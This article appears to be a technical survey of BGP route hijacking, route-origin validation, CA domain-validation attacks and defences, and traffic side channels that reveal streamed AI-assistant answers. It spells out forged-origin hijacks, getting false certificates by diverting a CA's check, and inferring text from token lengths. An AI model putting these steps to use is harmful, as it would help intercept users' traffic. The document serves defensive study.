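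The result is a label, and the operator decides what to do with it. Mohapatra and colleagues forbid router software from excluding a route because of its label unless the operator has configured it to. An operator may reject invalid routes or give them a lower preference. Lowering the preference protects much less, because routers compare preferences only between routes to the same prefix. For addresses in a small block, they would still use an invalid route to that block over a valid route to the larger block around it.

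ROV also introduces a risk of cutting off legitimate sites. An attacker who can insert or remove records may get a site's true route labeled invalid, and networks that reject invalid routes will then cut off the site. If the check doesn't run at all, routes should be labeled "not found" by default. Networks usually accept routes with that label, so traffic keeps flowing but false routes also get through.

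### A worked example

Suppose AS 64500 belongs to a company that serves an AI model and originates 10.20.0.0/16. The API servers are in one small part of that block, 10.20.5.0/24. AS 64666 is the attacker. (These addresses and AS numbers are reserved for private use or documentation, so no real network is involved.)

The company first publishes a ROA that allows AS 64500 to originate 10.20.0.0/16 with a maximum length of 24. It later replaces this with a ROA whose maximum length is 16. The table gives the ROV results for the real route and three false ones, including when the company has published no ROA.

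| Announcement | AS path | ROA with maximum length 24 | ROA with maximum length 16 | No ROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real route to 10.20.0.0/16 | 64500 | Valid | Valid | Not found |
| False route to 10.20.5.0/24 | 64666 | Invalid | Invalid | Not found |
| False route to 10.20.5.0/24, forged origin | 64666 64500 | Valid | Invalid | Not found |
| False route to 10.20.0.0/16, forged origin | 64666 64500 | Valid | Valid | Not found |

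In the first attack, AS 64666 announces the /24 under its own number. Both ROAs cover the /24, because it lies inside 10.20.0.0/16, but neither names AS 64666, so the route is invalid under either one. A network that rejects invalid routes won't use it, but that network's traffic can still reach the attacker if a network further along the path accepts the route.

In the second attack, AS 64666 puts 64500 at the end of the path, posing as a neighbor passing on the company's own route. This is a forged-origin hijack, a false route that lists the rightful origin AS. The route is valid under the looser ROA because the origin matches and the prefix length, 24, does not exceed the maximum. It is also the only route specific to 10.20.5.0/24, since the company announces only the /16, and routers prefer the more specific prefix however long its path. Networks that accept the route will send the attacker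 all traffic addressed to the API servers.

The ROA authorizes 511 prefixes (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256), from the whole /16 down to each /24. The company intended only to let itself announce smaller blocks if it ever needed to. Because it announces just one of these prefixes, an attacker could announce any of the other 510 in its name with no competing announcement. *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements from June 2017 in which 12 percent of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length longer than the prefix itself, and 84 percent of those were open to this attack.

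Under the stricter ROA, the forged /24 fails because its prefix length exceeds the maximum of 16. The attacker can still use the third attack, announcing the whole /16 with the forged origin. ROV can't reject this announcement, because the prefix, length and origin are all correct and only the claimed link between AS 64666 and AS 64500 is false. But the false route now competes with a real one for the same prefix. Its path is also one step longer than if AS 64666 had originated the block itself, a disadvantage when networks choose between otherwise equal routes. Networks may still choose it if they are close to the attacker or if their business arrangements favor the neighbor that offers it. Gilad and colleagues consider this hijack significantly less damaging than the forged /24, but it diverts the customer traffic it captures just as completely.

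Without a ROA, ROV can't tell any of the four routes apart. An operator could reject every route labeled not found, but that would also cut off every legitimate network that hasn't published ROAs. *Route Validation* (Huston and Michaelson, 2012) explains that a route no ROA covers can't reliably be called invalid while deployment is partial. Deployment is still partial. ROAs covered 57.1 percent of globally routable IPv4 prefixes in March 2025, according to figures in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). If no ROA covers the prefix, AS 64666 doesn't need to forge the origin. It can announce the /24 under its own number, and networks that run ROV will normally accept it.

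Mohapatra and colleagues wrote that an attacker can defeat route origin validation (ROV) simply by adding the valid origin to a forged route, and that ROV is better regarded as protection against misconfiguration than as security "in the strong sense". That seems fair for ROV on its own. But where networks enforce it, a strict route origin authorization (ROA) removes the attacker's best option, which is to announce a smaller address block that no one else is announcing.

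### The cost of a strict maximum length

RFC 9319, by Gilad and colleagues, recommends minimal ROAs, which list exactly the prefixes that an AS announces. It advises operators to generally avoid the maximum-length field, because a ROA can list several prefixes individually. The main exception is an AS that announces every smaller block the field would allow.

The drawback of the strict ROA is that it can delay the company's response to a hijack. Suppose AS 64666 announces 10.20.5.0/24. Networks that reject invalid routes ignore the false one, but others accept it. To recover traffic from those networks, the company would want to announce the same /24 itself, but its own ROA makes that announcement invalid too. Networks that run ROV will drop it, so it may never reach the networks near the attacker, where it is most needed. The company can publish a new ROA, but RPKI records spread considerably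 more slowly than BGP announcements. With the looser ROA, the company's /24 announcement would have been valid immediately.

Services that filter out denial-of-service attacks have a similar problem. During an attack, the service announces part of its customer's address space from its own AS, removes the attack traffic and returns the rest to the customer. A ROA created after the attack starts would probably take effect too late, so the customer has to authorize the service's AS in advance. Between attacks, the ROA covers a prefix that nobody is announcing, and a hijacker can exploit it by announcing that prefix with the service's AS number forged as the origin. Gilad and colleagues accept the risk in this case but want the ROA to include only the blocks the service might announce.

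They recommend minimal ROAs even where the defender may need an emergency route. A minimal ROA prevents much of the harm, and the areas where a defensive route gets lost should shrink as more networks adopt ROV. A victim can also arrange direct BGP sessions with networks that would otherwise never receive its defensive routes. A minimal ROA looks like the right choice for an AI service because it causes trouble only during an attack, while a loose one exposes the servers every day.

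A company with a small, valuable block can avoid most of the dilemma by announcing it all the time. If AS 64500 permanently announces both 10.20.0.0/16 and 10.20.5.0/24 and lists both in its ROA, a forged /24 has to compete with the real one. A forged /16 attracts no traffic for the API servers from any network that has the real /24. The attacker can't easily use a smaller block either, because a /25 would be invalid and most networks ignore IPv4 prefixes longer than /24.

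### Checking the rest of the path

ROV looks only at the last number in the path. Three other mechanisms examine more of it, or a different part.

| Mechanism | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGPsec | A signature from each AS in the path, which also names the AS it sent the route to | Whether each AS was supposed to pass the route on, and any route that arrives without signatures | Proposed Standard since 2017 (RFC 8205), with very little use |
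| ASPA | Whether the links in the path fit the lists of providers that ASes have signed | Links of ASes that have published no list, and some false links that a provider presents to its own customers | Internet draft, close to leaving its working group in August |
| First-AS enforcement | Whether the first number in the path belongs to the neighbor that sent the route | Every later number in the path | Optional check in the BGP specification of 2006 (RFC 4271) |

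BGPsec is the most direct defense against a forged origin. When AS 64500 sends its route to a provider, AS 64501, it signs a statement that includes the prefix and the number 64501. AS 64501 adds its own signature and the number of the next AS, and each AS along the path does the same. AS 64666 can't claim to have received the route directly from AS 64500, because it has no signature from AS 64500 naming 64666 as the recipient.

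BGPsec's chain of signatures holds only if every AS along the route takes part. The first AS that doesn't take part passes the route on as ordinary BGP, without signatures, and while most routes are unsigned, a network can't practically reject them. Early adopters therefore get little protection, even though they need new software and a lot of extra computation. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (Giaconia, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes BGPsec's deployment as extremely slow. Even full deployment wouldn't prevent route leaks, in which a network passes a genuine route to neighbors that weren't meant to receive it.

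Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) takes a less demanding approach. An AS publishes a signed RPKI record of its transit providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Other networks then check whether a path is consistent with these customer-provider relationships. A normal path goes up from customer to provider, may cross between two peers (networks that exchange traffic as equals), and then goes down from provider to customer. If a path goes down and then up again, a customer is carrying traffic between two of its own providers, which is a common form of route leak.

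Suppose AS 64500 lists AS 64501 as its only provider, and AS 64666 announces the forged /16 to its own provider, AS 64510. AS 64510 received the route from a customer, so every step in the path should lead from a customer to a provider. Using ASPA, AS 64510 checks the step from 64500 to 64666, finds that 64666 isn't on 64500's list, and rejects the route, even though it passed the check against the strict ROA.

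ASPA doesn't catch this forged route everywhere. If AS 64666 announces it to its own customers, they can't rule out that AS 64666 and AS 64500 are peers, because ASPA records list only providers. An AS may legitimately pass a peer's routes to its customers, so the path looks plausible. ASPA also can't show that AS 64500 sent the announcement, because it checks only whether the path is plausible. BGPsec would check whether each AS signed it.

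The specification for checking paths, a draft by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), was in its 27th revision at the start of August. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes RFCs, had reached consensus on the draft, which was awaiting the write-up that goes with it to the next stage of approval. *Early Review of draft-ietf-sidrops-aspa-verification-26* (Yee, 2026), an outside review, had found it ready apart from minor corrections. *Coordinating ASPA Publication* (Snijders, 2026) grouped it with two companion documents that the working group wants to finish alongside it. A separate draft, *ASPA-based AS_PATH Verification for BGP Export* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proposes that networks also run the check on routes they are about to send, which would stop some leaks at the source. No working group had adopted it by July.

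ASPA depends on the attacker leaving their own number in the path. AS 64666 could instead remove its number and send AS 64510 a path containing only 64500. If AS 64510 accepts this and adds its own number, its customers receive the path "64510 64500". The origin is valid, and the two networks might be peers. The false path is also one step shorter than before, so its length no longer puts it at a disadvantage against the real one. *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* (Herdes, Walters and Zhang) describes a similar case in which the victim loses traffic despite having published a correct ROA and a correct ASPA record.

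First-AS enforcement blocks routes whose path doesn't start with the neighbor's own AS number. The check needs no cryptography, because AS 64510's operator had to enter the neighbor's AS number when setting up the session. If the neighbor is AS 64666 and a path from it starts with 64500, the router should drop the route. The BGP specification allows this check but doesn't require it, so operators can't assume that others do it. Route servers, which redistribute routes at internet exchanges, are a legitimate exception because they normally leave their own AS numbers out of the path.

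The gap has had practical consequences. Herdes and colleagues at the network company Cloudflare examined hijacks from April 2026 reported by the anti-spam organization Spamhaus. One path for an address block belonging to the French carrier Orange ran through two Mexican companies, an implausible way to reach an unused French AS. Another path placed Cloudflare next to a network that Cloudflare says it doesn't connect to. Herdes and colleagues conclude that the hijacker invented these paths and left out their own AS number, and that the first real network in the paths, the hosting company Gcore, had apparently not enforced the rule.

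First-AS enforcement does not block the original forged path, "64666 64500", because that path correctly starts with the attacker's own AS number. But it forces the attacker to appear in the path, which lets ASPA test the link they claim to AS 64500. The two checks are therefore much more effective together than separately, at least in networks upstream of the attacker.

### Encryption and the path that packets take

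These mechanisms apply to the messages routers use to exchange routes, and they do not encrypt prompts, answers or weights. The routing messages also remain readable. Touch and colleagues state that TCP-AO does not support encryption. A carrier on a fully valid route can still copy everything it forwards, so TLS has to keep the contents private.

None of these protections prove which physical route packets take. An AS path lists networks, and one AS may own cables and buildings on several continents, so a genuine path doesn't reveal which countries the traffic crosses. A network can also announce one path and forward packets along another. In the April hijacks, Spamhaus found that traffic went to a network behind Gcore in Chicago and never passed through the Mexican companies' networks in the announced path. A hosting provider can also redirect packets for a single server inside the rightful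 AS without making any BGP announcement that others could check.

A network's traffic can be misdirected even when every route in its own routing table is true, because each network along the way makes its own forwarding decision and the sender can't see those decisions. Suppose an API customer's network sends its traffic through a carrier that runs ROV, and that carrier hands it to a second one that doesn't. An attacker, AS 64666, announces 10.20.5.0/24 under its own number. The first carrier rejects the false route, so the customer's network receives only the real route to 10.20.0.0/16. The customer's packets follow that route to the second carrier, which has accepted the false /24 and forwards them to the attacker.

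Chen and colleagues call this stealthy hijacking and attribute it to the partial deployment of ROV. The first carrier's filter hides the attack without preventing it, so the customer's network can discover the diversion only by tracing where test packets go or by consulting routing data from other parts of the internet.

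## Experiments and measurements on certificate issuance and route validation

An interceptor who diverts a certificate authority's (CA's) check of domain control may obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's domain. Researchers have tested this by hijacking their own addresses, and the results have changed how CAs work.

### How a CA checks control of a domain

In the earlier example, an AI company (AS 64500) has its API servers in 10.20.5.0/24, and an attacker controls AS 64666. Suppose the attacker now wants a certificate for the API's domain name.

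1. The attacker asks a CA for a certificate for that domain and submits their own public key.
2. The CA replies with a challenge, typically a random token that the applicant has to place on the domain's website.
3. The attacker announces a false route to 10.20.5.0/24.
4. The CA looks up the domain's address and requests the token over plain HTTP. The request follows the false route to the attacker's server, which returns the token.
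5. The CA concludes that the applicant controls the domain and signs the certificate.

The CA can't rely on TLS to authenticate the server in step 4, because a site applying for its first certificate doesn't have one yet. Other common checks have the same weakness. A CA may look for the token in the domain's DNS records (which translate names into addresses) or email the domain's administrator, but either way its traffic crosses the open internet.

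The attacker needs the false route only during the check. They can then withdraw it and keep the certificate for a later interception. They also need to divert only one CA's traffic, since customers' software accepts certificates from any CA it trusts.

### The 2018 attacks

In 2018, a group at Princeton University used BGP hijacks to try to obtain false certificates from real CAs. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, by Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues, describes how the group registered domains, hosted them on addresses it controlled, and hijacked those addresses. The group obtained false certificates from all five leading CAs: Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign. Several signed within seconds of checking control of the domain. The group could then decrypt encrypted traffic to its own site.

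The experiments used five kinds of false route. Two announced a smaller address block than the victim's, one with a forged origin and one without, and two announced a block of the same size. The fifth announced a smaller block but kept a working route to the victim, so the attacker could forward the traffic it attracted. This attack is much harder to notice because the site stays reachable throughout. It requires a network with at least two providers, one to attract the traffic and one to forward it.

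Birge-Lee and colleagues collected 1.8 million certificates from public logs and looked up the domains' address blocks to estimate how many real sites were exposed. Of the domains, 72 percent were in blocks larger than a /24, so any AS could in principle have attracted all traffic to them by announcing a smaller block. An average of 70 percent of ASes could have succeeded against a given domain by falsely announcing a block of equal size.

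The 72 percent figure is based on address block sizes, so it overstates the exposure of sites whose operators had published strict route origin authorizations (ROAs). Networks that run route origin validation (ROV) would have rejected some of the false routes, but few networks filtered routes in 2018. The experiment leaves little doubt that the attack worked.

### Checking from several places

A false route for an address block the same size as the real route's usually diverts only part of the internet's traffic, so a CA can often detect it by repeating its check from several places. If one machine reaches the attacker's server while another reaches the real one, the results differ and the CA can refuse to sign the certificate. The industry calls this repeated checking multi-perspective issuance corroboration (MPIC).

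Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, adopted multi-vantage-point validation in February 2020, partly because of the Princeton experiment. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes the design. One of Let's Encrypt's own data centers had to find the token first. At least two of three remote machines, rented from Amazon in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, then had to find it too, a requirement called the quorum rule. Because the data center's check always had to succeed, the remote checks could block certificates but never cause Let's Encrypt to issue one it would previously have refused.

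The group tested the system with real hijacks of its own addresses. In one test, the victim's site connected to the internet through the University of Wisconsin and the attacker through Northeastern University. The false route captured traffic from Let's Encrypt's main data centers and from Frankfurt, but traffic from Oregon and Ohio still reached the real site. The checks from those two locations failed, one more than the rule allowed, so Let's Encrypt refused the certificate. If the attacker had also captured Ohio's traffic, the failed check from Oregon alone would not have blocked the certificate.

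Across 62 attacker-victim pairs, the old single check would have stopped 48 percent of the attacks. The two-of-three rule stopped 67 percent, and requiring all three remote machines to agree would have stopped 94 percent. In the four attacks that got past the strictest rule, the attacker had much better network connections than the victim.

Remote checks also fail when there is no attack, so Let's Encrypt did not adopt the strictest rule. About half of these failures came from DNS problems, mostly when a domain owner had just changed a record and some of the domain's name servers didn't have the new version yet. Over 20 days in September 2020, 1.2 percent of checks passed at the main data center and failed at a remote machine. The quorum rule halved the number of certificates that Let's Encrypt refused because of such mismatches, and most applicants who were refused succeeded when they tried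 again.

### How much protection MPIC gives

Sixty-two test attacks can't represent the whole internet, so the Princeton group turned to simulation. In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (2023), Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues simulated attacks from 1,000 randomly chosen ASes on about 1.35 million domains from Let's Encrypt's logs. They measured each domain's resilience, the share of those ASes that could not obtain a false certificate for it.

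Their model includes attacks on the name servers that a CA consults to find a domain's address. An attacker who diverts traffic meant for a name server can answer the CA with the address of their own machine. Including name servers multiplies the number of address blocks an attacker can target by about five and lowers median resilience under Let's Encrypt's rule from 94.6 to 75.6 percent. Existing ROAs raise it to 88.6 percent because they leave the attacker only the forged-origin route, which is less effective.

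Cimaszewski and colleagues' abstract compares this 88 percent with 76 percent for a check from a single vantage point, but their detailed results suggest a wider gap. With one vantage point, median resilience falls to about 42 percent when attacks on name servers are included, and existing ROAs raise it by only around 12 points.

They also tested more than 11,000 other arrangements, changing the number and location of vantage points and how many could disagree.

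| Remote vantage points | Checks that may fail | Median resilience |
|---|---|---|
| The original three, all at Amazon | 1 | 88.6% |
| One more at Amazon, in Stockholm | 1 | 93.2% |
| Two more at Google, in Tokyo and Singapore | 1 | 97.5% |
| The original three | 0 | 96.5% |
| Two more, at two other cloud providers | 0 | 99.3% |

The original rule was weak because two of the three remote machines were in the United States, so the CA could issue a certificate even if the check from Frankfurt failed. Adding a machine in Stockholm meant that an attacker had to divert traffic from at least one European machine. Spreading machines across cloud providers also helped, because a provider's data centers tend to exchange traffic with the same networks and therefore accept the same false routes.

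The median is for a random attacker, and real attackers may be better placed. Against 13 networks with a history of hijacking, median resilience was 69 percent with Let's Encrypt's rule and 39 percent with a single check.

Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, used about 1,500 real hijacks of their own addresses instead of simulation. They recorded where each hijack sent traffic from 106 machines at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and also tested the production systems of Let's Encrypt and Cloudflare. Without MPIC, the best single location had a median resilience of 53 percent. Let's Encrypt, which by then had four remote vantage points, reached 82 percent, and Cloudflare, which required all eight of its machines to agree, reached 97 percent. These figures assume no ROAs. With ROAs at their May 2025 level, Let's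 Encrypt rises to 92 percent and Cloudflare to 98 percent.

The simulation had put Let's Encrypt at 94.6 percent under the most similar conditions, which had no ROAs, no attacks on name servers, and one fewer vantage point than the real test. The real figure of 82 percent suggests that simulations can give figures that are too high, but part of the difference may come from the choice of attackers. In the real test, attackers and victims all used data centers of one hosting company, Vultr, while the simulation drew attackers at random from the whole internet. The 2025 test also left out name servers, so its figures don't reflect the weakness that did the most damage in the simulation.

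### More specific routes

These resilience figures all concern false routes to an address block of the same size as the victim's. Neither study presents MPIC as a defense against false routes to a smaller block, and Birge-Lee and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that MPIC does not protect against them. Such a route can spread worldwide. Every vantage point that accepts it will reach the attacker's server, and the CA will see perfect agreement.

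Cimaszewski and colleagues largely leave out hijacks that announce a smaller address block, for several reasons. Monitoring services can easily detect a new block of this kind when it appears across the whole internet. Operators can also use the defenses described earlier, a strict ROA or a permanently announced /24 for important servers.

These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on work that many site operators and carriers have not done. A monitoring alert may also arrive after the CA has signed the certificate. Separately, Cimaszewski and colleagues found that only 29 percent of domains were immune, with every relevant server either in a /24 or behind a strict ROA and a path that fully enforced it. More ROV and correct maximum lengths in ROAs could raise that to 62 percent. An AI company that announces only a /16 and has no ROA should therefore not be reassured by the 88 percent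 figure, because an attacker can announce the /24 around its API servers and MPIC may well give no warning.

### What CAs now have to do

The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, made MPIC compulsory by ballot. Since September 2025, a CA has had to refuse a certificate if MPIC fails. According to the Swiss CA SwissSign, the rules first required two remote vantage points at least 500 kilometers apart, then three from March 2026, and will require five by December. Version 2.2.9 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), the latest, dates from August.

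A certificate authority (CA) may still issue a certificate if one of two to five remote vantage points disagrees, or if two of six or more do. A CA that adds a sixth vantage point and then uses the looser rule can become slightly less resilient. In the 2025 tests, median resilience was at least 89 percent for the best arrangements of five and at least 87 percent for the best arrangements of six.

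If a certificate authority (CA) allows two of the machines that check a request to disagree, placing one machine in each region of the world is a poor choice, because an attacker can ignore any region that has only one or two machines. Birge-Lee and colleagues found that many of the best arrangements put three machines in each of two regions and the CA's own data center in a third.

ROV at the vantage points would help against false routes to smaller blocks. As of July 2025, the section on *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* recommended, but explicitly did not require, that vantage points send their traffic through networks that reject RPKI-invalid routes.

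### The fault of April 2026

CAs can also carry out domain checks incorrectly. On 3 April 2026 SSL.com, an American CA, reported a fault in its use of EJBCA, software that many CAs run. EJBCA's automated certificate service had approved domains using only the remote checks, without the CA's own main check. SSL.com revoked about 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours, according to Wayne (2026) in *EJBCA*, a discussion on Mozilla's certificate policy mailing list. HARICA, a Greek CA, had the same problem.

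SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) describes the fault as a breach of policy but not a security issue, since the remote checks had succeeded and there was no sign that anyone had wrongly received a certificate. That seems broadly fair, because removing the main check from the best arrangements in the 2025 tests lowered median resilience by only about three percentage points. But the 2020 design relied on remote checks never being able to approve a domain by themselves, and the fault removed that safeguard.

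The faulty setup may also have failed to check DNSSEC, a system of signed DNS records. In a mailing list reply for Open MPIC, the open-source project whose code ran the remote checks, Henry Birge-Lee wrote that the code is not meant to replace the main check and doesn't handle DNSSEC. If nothing else in the setup checked the signatures, domains that had done the extra work of setting up DNSSEC didn't get its protection.

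The revocations also matter to API operators because a site with one of these certificates had to replace it within about a day. Automated renewal makes this easy, but an operator whose customers had pinned the old certificate would have needed them to update their software first.

### Stealthy hijacking in real routing data

In a stealthy hijack, the sender's network rejects a false route, but a carrier further along the path accepts it. These hijacks can affect CAs as well as customers. Chen and colleagues looked for them in public routing data and then estimated how often they could succeed.

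The first part of the study used daily snapshots of routing tables from three collection points, in North America, Europe and Asia, over two months from January 2025. Each snapshot held about 50 million routes from more than 370 vantage points. The study looked for pairs of routes in which one network had only the valid route to a block of addresses, while another network on that route had an invalid route to all or part of the same block. It kept a case only if the suspicious origin also conflicted with two other kinds of registration record.

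Chen and colleagues found 110 distinct incidents, of which 91 involved a smaller block. Of the 110, 67 showed signs of ordinary but careless network management, such as leasing out addresses without updating the records. The other 43 had no such explanation, but they weren't necessarily attacks, and some were probably mistakes. The researchers don't claim that anyone stole data.

One of the unexplained cases lasted throughout the study. SingNet in Singapore announced 203.127.0.0/16, and an apparently unrelated network in another country announced 203.127.225.0/24. The carrier SEACOM rejected the invalid /24, and its routing table showed nothing wrong. But SEACOM still sent traffic for those addresses to another carrier, Sparkle, which had accepted the false route.

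More than 40 percent of the incidents were visible from only one vantage point. A company that watches a few public feeds for hijacks of its API addresses could easily miss such an incident.

For the second part, Chen and colleagues built a model of routing between 77,600 autonomous systems (ASes) and simulated attacks for combinations of a sender, a destination and a hijacker. The table compares the current partial use of route origin validation (ROV) with an internet without it. In a direct hijack, the sender's own network accepts the false route.

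| False route | Direct hijack, no ROV | Direct hijack, current ROV | Stealthy hijack, current ROV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller block | 98.6% | 41.9% | 14.1% |
| Same block | 35.4% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The main result, 14.1 percent, does not mean that ROV has made hijacking more likely. For a smaller block, the direct and stealthy cases add up to 56 percent, well below the 98.6 percent without ROV. However, some attacks that would previously have appeared in the sender's routing table no longer do, which makes them harder to detect and investigate. For particular pairs of hijacker and destination, a stealthy hijack succeeded against up to 99.5 percent of senders.

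The model found up to 95.9 percent of the incidents in a set of real cases. Hijacking was possible in every case, so the test shows that the model rarely misses a possible hijack, but it doesn't measure how often the model predicts one wrongly.

The results also apply to CAs. Invalid routes can affect a CA even if all of its vantage points are in networks that run ROV, because its requests have to cross other networks to reach the domain, and any of these may have accepted a false /24. The risk is much smaller when the false route covers a block the same size as the real one, which is the kind of attack MPIC can handle.

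Chen and colleagues expect the risk of stealthy hijacks to shrink. In their simulations, it rose as the first networks adopted ROV, fell as more did, and was close to zero once over 40 percent of ASes used it. The risk could fall faster if certain networks adopted ROV first, because just 245 of the ASes that accept false routes account for 80 percent of the possible stealthy hijacks.

### How widely networks use ROAs and ROV

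ROA coverage of IPv4 prefixes, 57.1 percent in March 2025, was only 41 percent when Cimaszewski and colleagues did their analysis.

The number of networks that filter with ROV is much less certain, because networks don't have to announce that they filter and researchers must infer it from how traffic behaves. Chen and colleagues combined three sources from March 2025. Measurements by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, found that 2,575 of 43,042 ASes (6 percent) rejected at least 80 percent of invalid routes. The RoVista project found 6,655 of 32,486 (about 20 percent). Cloudflare listed 165 ASes that filter fully. Chen and colleagues counted an AS as filtering if any source did, which gave 7,275, or 9.4 percent of all ASes. This is a generous count, and their risk estimates depend on it.

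ASes also differ greatly in importance. One big carrier that filters protects far more traffic than a hundred small edge networks, so 9.4 percent of ASes could protect much more or much less than 9.4 percent of traffic.

ASPA is at a much earlier stage, and networks can't yet count on others to enforce it.

None of these studies covers AI services separately, but many AI APIs run on large cloud or delivery networks, which have above-average ROA coverage. In Cimaszewski and colleagues' data, ROAs covered 98 to 100 percent of the name-server prefixes of Cloudflare, Amazon, Akamai and Google. Coverage doesn't show whether the ROAs are strict. A customer or developer can check this for a particular API by looking up its addresses and comparing the announced prefix with the maximum length in the ROA. A maximum length beyond what the network announces allows the forged-origin hijack described earlier.

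### Certificate transparency, CAA and DNSSEC

API operators can also protect themselves against false certificates without waiting for carriers, most simply by watching certificate transparency logs. CAs submit the certificates they issue to these public logs, and the major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. If a hijacker deceives an honest CA, the false certificate will therefore normally appear in the logs, where the operator can spot it and ask the CA to revoke it.

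For API traffic, certificate transparency is mainly a way to discover an attack. Logging doesn't prevent a certificate authority (CA) from issuing a certificate to an attacker, who can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. A log may take up to a day to publish an entry, and many programs that call AI APIs don't check for proof of logging or notice that a CA has revoked a certificate.

Certification authority authorization (CAA) can prevent an attacker from obtaining a false certificate. A CAA record is a DNS entry that names the certification authorities (CAs) allowed to issue certificates for a domain, and every public CA has to check it before issuing one. A basic CAA record helps only a little, because the attacker can apply to the permitted CA, which will run its usual check and may be just as easy to deceive.

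Account binding closes that gap by naming the domain owner's account at the CA in the record, along with the CA itself. An attacker who diverts all of the CA's traffic to the web server and returns the right token is still making the request from the wrong account. To get the certificate, they would have to steal the account's private key. Account binding works only if the permitted CA supports it, so the operator should confirm this first.

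However, the CA looks up the CAA record over the same internet, so an attacker who diverts its query to the domain's name server can reply that no such record exists. MPIC also covers this lookup, but it does not protect against a false route that spreads everywhere.

DNSSEC protects the lookup. The domain owner signs the DNS records, and a CA that verifies the signatures will reject a forged answer, including a false claim that a record is missing. DNSSEC alone does not protect the later HTTP request. Even with the correct address, the CA may reach the attacker's server if the route to that address is false.

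Together, an account-bound CAA record and DNSSEC protect against the attack that MPIC can't stop. If the company in the example signed its DNS records and allowed only its own account at one CA to obtain certificates, an attacker who spread a false /24 across the whole internet still couldn't obtain a certificate from a CA that follows the rules. The operator can also have the CAA record allow only checks through DNS, so that control of the web server's address no longer counts as proof of control over the domain.

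This protection is cheap compared with building a private network, but it was rare when Cimaszewski and colleagues measured it. Only 5.6 percent of the domains in their data had DNSSEC signatures at every step of the lookup. DNSSEC can also cause outages, because networks that verify it can't find a site if the operator lets a signature expire or makes a mistake when changing keys. For a busy API, such an outage may seem a more immediate danger than a hijack.

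## Experiments on what encrypted API traffic reveals

An observer who can't decrypt a connection to an AI service can still record the size, timing and direction of each encrypted message. If the answer arrives a few letters at a time, these records can reveal the subject of a conversation and sometimes its wording. Researchers have shown this on commercial services since 2024, and several providers have changed how they send answers as a result.

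### Why streamed answers leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. A file download reveals little beyond its total size, because the server cuts the file into full records of equal size. A language model, however, generates its answer one token at a time, and most services send each token immediately so that users can start reading. An answer of 300 tokens can therefore give an observer 300 sizes and 300 intervals, all of which depend on the text. The prompt leaks much less, because it usually travels in one piece and shows only its total length.

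Suppose a service adds 120 bytes of formatting and encryption to every token, and an observer records five messages of 124, 123, 125, 125 and 121 bytes. Subtracting 120 from each gives token lengths of 4, 3, 5, 5 and 1. Tokens normally include the space before a word, so the answer probably consists of a four-letter word, a two-letter word, two more four-letter words and a punctuation mark. "Take it with food." and "Stay in your home." both fit these lengths.

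Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. The sizes then grow from 124 to 127, 132, 137 and 138 bytes, and the differences give the same lengths. The observer can find the 120 bytes of overhead by opening an account and inspecting their own traffic.

### The token-length attack of 2024

Token lengths alone leave far too many possible sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) count nearly 800,000 ways to fill two blanks in one short sentence with a four-letter and a five-letter noun. To choose between the possibilities, they trained one small language model to turn token lengths into the opening of an answer, and another to continue from the last guessed sentence.

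Weiss and colleagues trained their attack on a public collection of GPT-4 conversations. Assistants reuse the same phrases, especially at the start of an answer, and the attack depends heavily on this repetition. When they trained on ordinary web text instead, their success rate on the openings of answers fell from 55 to 5 percent.

Their best-known result is that, using token lengths without any network disturbance, they accurately reconstructed 29 percent of the answers' opening segments, each roughly a sentence, and inferred the topic of 55 percent. For whole answers, they inferred the topic of 38 percent and accurately reconstructed about 5 percent. On captured traffic, the share of opening segments whose topic they inferred ranged from 53 percent for custom chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace to 18 percent for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

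It is also generous to say that these guesses reveal the "topic". Weiss and colleagues counted a guess as successful if its similarity score exceeded 0.5. One successful guess changed a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep patterns. Another replaced mental focus and productivity with weight loss and inflammation. An observer would learn the general area but could be quite wrong about what worried the user.

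Weiss and colleagues examined 16 services and found that 11, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, leaked token lengths. They proposed padding each message by a random amount, sending tokens in groups, or sending the whole answer at once. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, introduced random padding in March 2024.

### Whisper Leak and the problem of rare topics

Grouping tokens makes reconstruction harder because the observer sees only their combined length. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, therefore tried the easier task of recognizing one topic without recovering any text. The observer in their scenario only records traffic, and might be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

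McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question asking whether it is legal, and sent each version 100 times to every model they tested, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognize wordings that weren't in the training data.

They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and intervals. The first, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The third adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, by turning each size and interval into an artificial word.

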